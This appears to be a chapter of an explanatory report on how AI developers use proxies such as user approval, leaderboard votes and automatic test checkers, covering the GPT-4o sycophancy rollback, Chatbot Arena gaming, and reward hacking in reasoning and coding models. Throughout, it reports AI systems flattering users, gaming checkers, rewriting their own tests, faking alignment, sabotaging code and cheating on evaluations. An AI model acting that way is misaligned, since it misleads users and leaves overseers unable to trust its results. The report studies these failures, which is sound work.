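At least one large developer, Anthropic, has published a score that penalises wrong answers. Its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score", which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. This rewards guessing only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. However, Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 in late 2025 as an example of a developer using plain accuracy as the headline result for SimpleQA, contrary to the intentions of the test's designers. Two companies are too few to show what most developers do.

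Research on abstention has grown, and *I-CALM* (2026) describes abstention as a capability with its own metrics and benchmarks. Much of this work consists of separate tests, an approach that Kalai and colleagues considered insufficient.

Newer models still differ greatly in how often they guess. Live in the Future, a secondary source, gives hallucination rates on a test called AA-Omniscience of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so the 86% is presumably the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining. GPT-5.5 also had the highest score of the three on the Intelligence Index, an overall ranking that combines several tests. It scored 60, and the other two scored 57.

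## User approval as the objective in ChatGPT and Chatbot Arena

Many questions people ask a chatbot, such as how to word an apology or whether to leave a job, have no stored answer to grade against, so developers often use people's approval instead. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the website Chatbot Arena ranks language models by visitors' votes for the better of two anonymous answers. Approval proved a misleading measure in both places in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users and Meta announced a second-place Arena ranking that it had earned with a model it did not release.

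### Why developers want approval

Approval costs almost nothing to collect. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand of them clicked a rating button each week, the company would get 500,000 ratings. Buying that many at the $1 per rating assumed earlier would cost $500,000. The ratings also come from people with real questions of their own. Chatbot Arena had gathered 82 million votes by June 2026, according to Sacra's investor research piece *Arena owns model feedback loop*, and the company behind it also uses the votes in evaluations that it sells.

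Approval is also tied to income, because people who like a chatbot come back and may pay for it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. OpenAI's spokesperson defended it by saying that people return to a product they find useful.

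That is a fair argument for many uses. Somebody whose spreadsheet formulas keep failing will probably stop asking ChatGPT for them.

### How approval departs from benefit

Users usually rate an answer before they see its consequences. Suppose a woman asks whether to put her savings into a café. She may give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises the plan and a thumbs-down to one that predicts failure. When she finds out a year later which advice was better, she is unlikely to go back and change her rating. Ratings are much more reliable for faults that users can see at once, such as a formula that doesn't work.

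Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. Using approval as the objective can reward this directly. Before the April update, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of users who get a new version with that of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of the version that later proved sycophantic and were more likely to return to it daily. That version had also scored well on tests of intelligence, so flattery may explain only part of the preference. But when OpenAI released a less flattering model, GPT-5, that August, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend.

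Heavy use is also a doubtful sign of benefit. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, because unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. But a company that measures success by frequent use would count these users among its best results.

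### The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025

A week after the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI explains that it combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher training data.

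Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose, for example, that the main reward gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while signals based on user feedback give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 8. Two changes to the training each move a quarter of the total weight from the main reward to user feedback.

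| Changes adopted | Weight on user feedback | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Either one | 25% | 7.25 | 6.5 |
| Both | 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

An engineer who tested each change alone would see the frank answer win both times, but the flattering answer wins when both changes are made together. This is an example of misweighting in Pan and colleagues' classification.

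Before OpenAI launched the update, its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the updated model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

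The A/B test was a weak check for this fault because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measured much the same thing as the new reward. The translation competitions had a similar problem when entrants trained on the metrics used to judge them.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

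### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI knew about the general risk of sycophancy. It says it had discussed the behaviour in GPT-4o "for a while", and its published model specification discouraged it. But none of its pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy, and its launch process did not yet include research on related issues, such as emotional reliance. A test for sycophancy was feasible, because OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

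It is less clear whether anyone at OpenAI warned about this particular model. OpenAI says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the new version had seemed too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If they are right, somebody had identified the specific fault before the launch. The two accounts may be compatible, because a concern raised in a chat channel might not reach the formal test results. On either account, OpenAI knew that experienced testers had doubts when it launched the model.

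OpenAI deliberately put its metrics above its testers' judgment, but there is no evidence in these accounts that anyone at the company wanted a flattering model.

OpenAI's next step is better evidence of a deliberate trade-off. It went back to the version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept that version because an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. By then OpenAI knew of the flaw, but it chose to keep those gains rather than remove the flaw at once.

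Some OpenAI employees had worried about approval and retention much earlier. In 2020, the company's researchers looked into Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology, and found signs of emotional dependence. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

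The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases are not a measure of the harm done by the April update, which was live for only a few days, and they cannot establish how far the chatbot caused each crisis. But they explain why OpenAI came to treat what had looked like an irritating tone as a safety problem.

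### What changed after the rollback

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions and to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good. The last promise is the most relevant, because OpenAI went ahead with the April launch based on good A/B test results.

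GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that it was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and that OpenAI said it was less sycophantic. Outside tests found improvement in the related area of mental health, but a model could do well on them and still overpraise a business plan. In October, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI found it much better in simulated crises but still weak at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

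That same month, Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to the message. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A goal like this can affect the product without being part of any reward function. If two candidate models do equally well on safety tests, the one that brings more people back each day has an advantage.

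### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

OpenAI used user approval as one of several signals and could change its weight. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, users' votes decide the ranking. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one or declares a tie. Visitors ask new questions every day, so developers cannot simply memorise a fixed test.

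A plain count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The operators therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also apply to sport. It gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Arena calculates the model strengths that best fit all the votes. For example, if model A beats model B in two votes out of three, A is twice as strong as B. If B beats model C in three out of four, B is three times as strong as C. A should then be six times as strong as C and beat it in six votes out of seven, even if the two have never been compared directly. Arena converts the strengths to a points scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 means winning about 53%.

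The method can estimate accurately which model wins more votes, but it doesn't show whether people vote for the better answer. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI systems, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It gives examples in which voters chose an impressive answer over a correct one. Random votes would also have disagreed with Surge AI about half the time, so if its judgements were sound, those votes carried almost no information about quality. But Surge AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the figure depends heavily on which votes it picked. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues, without new data, that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users.

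### Meta's two versions of Llama 4

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the Arena, which put it in second place. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". Interconnects' *Llama 4* criticized Meta for not releasing that version.

The operators then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer than its opponents', with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The Arena's style control setting estimates how much features such as length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the scores. With the setting on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The operators also tested the standard, downloadable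 version, which ranked 32nd.

The fall to fifth suggests that style accounted for only part of the difference. The experimental version may have been better in ways voters cared about, or its style may have won votes in ways the setting did not capture. Either way, a developer who chose Llama 4 for its ranking got a different model from the one that was ranked.

### Choosing among private variants

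Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited 2 million Arena contests and 243 models. It found that developers could test several unnamed variants of a model at once and make only one public. In early 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, all before the Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena.

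Reporting only the best of many noisy scores inflates the result, as it does with repeated training runs. In a test of this on Chatbot Arena, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the company then running the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. The margins, about 20 points either way, do overlap, but this supports the criticism. If identical copies can score differently by luck, a developer who enters many can publish the one that scores highest. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

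A better objection is that the effect may be small. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper gives two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That gain also shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model starts with 3,000 votes and 11 extra points from luck, another 3,000 votes of equal weight would cut the excess to about 5.5.

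New votes remove luck, but they don't remove whatever made a variant appeal to voters. A variant that wins because it uses more emoticons will keep winning for as long as voters like emoticons. LMArena replied that any substantial gain must come from a better model and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. This follows if votes are the target, but if they are a proxy for good answers, private testing lets a developer optimise the proxy before anyone outside can check the result.

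Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought LMArena had missed the main point, that letting companies test dozens of models and hide all but one score encourages them to game the ranking.

The two sides also disagreed about whether this was an "unstated policy". LMArena had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and Willison (2024) quoted them on his blog the following month. But the rules apparently did not spell out that every developer could test multiple variants at once, since LMArena's reply promised that a future version would say so explicitly. LMArena said that any developer could have done it, capacity permitting. Academic laboratories may have been absent because they lacked access or because they had no models to test.

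### Who receives the data

Developers can learn from the questions people ask their models in the Arena, and the models shown most often collect the most questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. On some days, a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of contests. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

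LMArena also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open-source models in its reply, giving 40.9% for open models instead. Most of this gap comes from different definitions. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from those whose developers release only the weights. Together the two groups come to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

To test how training on Chatbot Arena data affects performance, researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. They compared each version's answers with those of one of Meta's models on 500 difficult questions from Arena users, using a language model as the judge.

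| Share of Arena data in training | Contests won | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues regard the lack of improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena. LMArena correctly answered that the experiment used no human votes, so it could not show a similar gain on the live site. Still, training on Arena questions very probably helps on the live site too, since 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word the next month. Whether this counts as gaming depends on how closely Arena questions resemble ordinary use. If the resemblance is close, the training also helps users, and that benefit might not show up on an exam in school subjects.

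### What the companies intended

The evidence of intent is stronger for Meta than for OpenAI. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta labelled the Arena version as optimised for conversation, and Arena's operators described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In an interview reported by The Decoder, Yann LeCun said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He had worked at Meta for more than a decade and was leaving to start his own company. Fortune (2026) also reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

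It is harder to show that Meta meant to deceive anyone. Its announcement mentioned an experimental version, and Heise notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. Meta denied a separate allegation that it had trained on test questions. The 27 private variants are weak evidence of intent by themselves, since developers often finish with several candidates and need some way to choose. The unequal shares of data would arise if the operators favoured large companies, but also if they showed visitors the strongest models.

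The two proxies also caused different kinds of harm. Thumbs-up data changed the model that ChatGPT's users talked to, so they noticed the fault within days, and OpenAI could correct it alone. Arena votes shaped a version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted for ranking, but the public received a different version, so the ranking misled people about which model was better. A company that gave up private testing would fall behind rivals that continued, even if all the companies would prefer a ranking without private testing. This resembles the collective trap, and Arena's operators were best placed to end it by changing the rules for everyone.

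### How far the Arena's rules have changed

By September 2025, LMArena was marking the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes had come in. It had originally planned to do this only in cases with more than 10 variants. The April 2026 version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring a developer that wants a leaderboard score shortly before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ.

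The table compares the five changes that Singh and colleagues called for with the latest rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the developer |
| Set a public limit on private variants | Developers may test several, as capacity allows |
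| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Give priority to models with uncertain scores | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Chatbot Arena's rules now make it harder for developers to advertise one model and release another, but they can still enter many variants and keep the one voters like best without disclosing the others.

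Arena has also corrected for some of the voters' biases. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 it found two biases in votes from a new kind of contest, which begins partway through an existing conversation. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry calculation, so that the bias no longer counts towards a model's strength. This works for features that a program can record, such as position or length. Flattery is much harder to correct for this way, because somebody first has to decide which praise the user deserved.

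In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Instead of relying on votes alone, the ranking also uses signs of success and failure in people's behaviour, such as whether they download the resulting file or have to try again. One of these signals, steerability, at first measured only whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to pass, and one that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Arena disclosed this flaw at the end of September and began scoring every conversation turn it could judge.

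## Automatic checkers as rewards for reasoning and coding models

Votes and thumbs-up ratings can reward a wrong answer that people like. In mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid this by using verifiable rewards, such as the result of a software test. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of these rewards and report that most openly released reasoning models now depend on them.

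### How training on a checker works

The method became popular after DeepSeek described it in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A checker gives each answer 1 point if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training program compares each answer's reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model to make the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

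The size of the adjustment depends on a number called the advantage. If an answer's reward is r, its advantage is

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers, which gives these advantages:

| Answers that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 16 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 of 16 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 of 16 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
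| 16 of 16 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a question it always or never gets right, and it learns most from a rare success. But the formula uses only the checker's result, so if the one answer that passes is wrong, it still gets an advantage of +3.87.

### Why DeepSeek preferred rules to a reward model

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero without human examples of reasoning. Its reward had two equally weighted parts, neither of which measured the quality of the reasoning. The accuracy reward depended on whether the model's final answer to a mathematics problem was correct or its program passed tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between designated markers, so that people could find it.

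Human ratings would have been too expensive at this scale. The training run lasted 10,400 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. At the $1 per rating assumed earlier, rating them all would have cost $5.3 million. DeepSeek estimates that computing for the whole run cost $202,000, assuming each processor rents for $2 per hour.

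DeepSeek had the resources to use a reward model for reasoning tasks but decided against it. It had observed that reward models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. DeepSeek thus adopted a simple proxy partly because it knew of a flaw in the more sophisticated alternative, unlike most of the developers in the earlier cases, who adopted one despite its flaws or without noticing them.

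DeepSeek also had direct evidence of that flaw. In one experiment, the reward for helpfulness kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. The company still needed reward models to make the final R1 model helpful and safe, but because of this problem it used their rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

Outside evidence mostly supports the choice. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that measured both kinds of checker on MATH-500, a set of math problems.

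| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% |

The pattern has exceptions, such as one reward model in the review that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Rules can also be needlessly strict, for example by marking "0.5" wrong because the answer key has "1/2". In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers written in a different form from the key.

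R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, since nothing in the reward discouraged this. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This slightly lowered coding performance in a test on a smaller model, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people find the result more readable.

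### What a passing test leaves out

A test suite is a proxy for working software, but it checks only the cases that somebody wrote down. Suppose a programmer wants a function that recognises leap years and writes three tests: 2023 is not a leap year, while 2024 and 2000 are. A function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three, but it wrongly classifies 1900 as a leap year. Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

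The function looks like an honest attempt, and many people would make the same mistake. A fourth test, for 1900, would catch it. Tests of this kind would not reveal that a function is badly organised or impossible for a colleague to maintain, because they check only what the code does.

DeepSeek evidently knew weak tests were a risk. It collected more than 7,000 programming contest problems whose official tests were not public, and had an older model write candidate tests for them. It then removed tests that rejected correct programs and selected ones that caught known incorrect programs. This filtering is sensible, but it protects only against mistakes similar to those in the incorrect programs DeepSeek had collected.

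Widely used test suites have similar gaps. Gupta and Joshi report that increasing the number of tests in HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark, 80-fold reduced models' pass rates by as much as 28.9%. Similarly, in mathematics, a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Whether that counts as an error depends on the target, because faulty reasoning matters to a student who wants to learn the method but may not matter to a user who needs only the number.

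### Why the kind of error matters more than the rate

Let FP be the probability that a checker accepts a wrong answer and FN the probability that it rejects a right one. A right answer then earns 1 − FN points on average and a wrong one earns FP, so the average advantage of being right is

J = 1 − FP − FN.

On MATH-500, J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language-model checker. If the errors are random, theory predicts that the model being trained will learn more slowly as J shrinks, learn nothing at J = 0, and get worse when J is negative.

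Random errors often do little damage. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. The model still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the errors. A different model collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, so the formula is not reliable for every model.

A checker's errors become much more harmful if a model can learn to trigger them. In a controlled arithmetic task, a model trained with a sound checker got 85.6% of the answers right. When the checker also accepted any answer that contained a particular word, the model learned to write the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. A low error rate before training gives little protection against this. If one in 500 early answers contains the word, an engineer who tests the checker on those answers will measure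 an error rate of about 0.2%, but training will then make such answers common.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies that how much harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and repeat it. They also describe the evidence as narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

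### Experiments with leaky and strict checkers

The cleanest way to measure the harm is to train the same model twice and change only the checker. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did this with a small coding model and 250 programming tasks, after preregistering the main analysis. Zhang trained one version with rewards from the tasks' original tests (about three per task) and the other with rewards from a newer set (about 105 per task), then used the larger set to score both versions on new tasks.

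The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the version trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on the new tasks. A gap of more than 0.75 points is unlikely, according to the analysis. Results were similar for two other model families.

Zhang audited all 2,821 programs from the first model family that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the newer ones. About 48% were really wrong, so overly strict new tests cannot account for all of the inflated reward. The untrained models already made the same kinds of error, and training did not make these errors more common. The models seem to have kept their existing mistakes rather than discovered a way to exploit the tests. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

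In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a clear effect in a different task. They gave models descriptions of several trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual checker tests only whether the rule gives the right direction for the trains in the question, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a general rule.

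The researchers also built a stricter checker that renames the trains before testing the rule, so a real rule about red cars still passes but a list of train names fails. They trained two copies of a model with the same procedure, one on each checker. Partway through training, the copy trained on the usual checker began to earn rewards for answers that failed the stricter one. The gap between its scores on the two checkers kept growing, while the other copy's gap stayed near zero.

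Some released models showed the same behaviour. The GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models, trained on verifiable rewards, sometimes listed the trains, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. GPT-5-mini used the shortcut 0 times at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 times at medium effort and 84 times at high effort. Comparing released models gives weaker evidence than the training experiment, because the models differ in many other ways. Some answers also disguised the list as a rule. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage concealment, but a model might also write the list in that form simply because it was told to write a rule.

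*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers an explanation for such conflicting results. The researchers trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the right answer to each problem and one chosen wrong answer. They kept the number of accepted wrong answers per problem constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

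| Problems that accept the same wrong answer | Share of rewarded answers that are wrong | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 64 | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| 64 of 64 | 16.0% | 84.0% |

Before training, about 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so when the checker rejects a mistake on one problem, the model also becomes less likely to make it on others. Training therefore tends to remove mistakes that the checker rewards on only one problem, but this process doesn't remove those it rewards on every problem.

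This explanation fits the other two experiments. A leap-year mistake earns a reward only on the leap-year task, and Zhang's wrong programs were mostly specific to their tasks, whereas listing the trains works on every problem in the set. Li and colleagues present the explanation only as a hypothesis. The 16% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, so it does not clearly show an increase from 12.8%. Changing the learning rate could also change whether hacking rose or fell. The difference between shared and isolated mistakes was more consistent.

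The outcome also depends on the policy's starting point. In simulations in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a policy that started with a hacked share of 0.1 improved on both the checker's reward and true correctness. With a starting share of 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and at 0.5 it fell throughout. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks in which a program could calculate the true reward exactly. Training on an overly lenient checker produced a lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every repetition, and the difference was statistically significant in most.

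### When a model learns to cheat

If a model can alter its own tests, it can pass them much more directly than by writing a plausible wrong program. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance merely stopped improving.

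In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers studied how learning to cheat affects a model's other behavior. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, including pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and attempting to sabotage code.

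After standard safety training on chat-style questions, the model behaved well in similar chats but still misbehaved when carrying out tasks on its own. Three measures helped: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. The last measure stopped the other misbehaviour even though the model still cheated, probably because a model that is allowed to take a shortcut does not learn to see itself as breaking the rules.

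The study shows that a flawed checker can do damage far beyond the tasks it grades, but not how often this happens. The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose environments they knew were vulnerable. The result also may not apply to ordinary weak tests. Zhang points out that honest-looking mistakes lack the cheating that seems to cause the wider misbehaviour, although that experiment did not test this.

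### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI endorsed and then abandoned

Developers also use test suites to compare finished models. SWE-bench gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs tests on its fix. Because many of the original problems were unfair, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. It published the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

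In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
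|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description does not mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description does not request | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests required a specific function name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used a different name failed.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If none of them could be passed fairly, the highest score a model could fairly get would be about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%.

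Models could also pass unfair tests by remembering the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI competes with the developers of the other two models, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use, but it also published the evidence against its own model.

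The audit looked mainly at failures, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. Gupta and Joshi looked for tests that were too lenient. They report that for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified problems they sampled, they found a fix that passed the tests even though they knew it was wrong.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which it called imperfect but less contaminated. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of the 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken problems, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation about five months after making it. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of AI models, had already dropped the test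 after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70% without cheating. Some of the broken problems must therefore have been passable, because a model guessed an unstated requirement, found the solution or wrote an incomplete fix that weak tests accepted. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. A flawed test can make a model look worse or better than it is, and the total score does not show which.

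### A measurement that depends on how to count cheating

Cheating can make a result almost meaningless even when the evaluators detect it. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a person. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* and R&D World give the resulting estimates:

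| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

Discarding the attempts removed much of the evidence from the longest tasks. The uncertainty interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

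The usual rule is reasonable for measuring how much work a user can rely on the model to do. It may understate what the model could do without cheating, since a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Training on flawed checkers is a plausible cause of the cheating, but the result does not establish this, because METR tested the model's behaviour and did not compare different ways of training it.

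noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* describes a more serious incident that followed in July, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. It reports that METR's August investigation concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the evaluation's scorer.

### Why developers keep using checkers

The gains from training with automatic checkers are a strong reason to use them. *DeepSeek-R1* lists hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power as the main requirements for better reasoning, and says large-scale human annotation is not needed. Once a developer has the questions and the checker, more training requires only more computing power.

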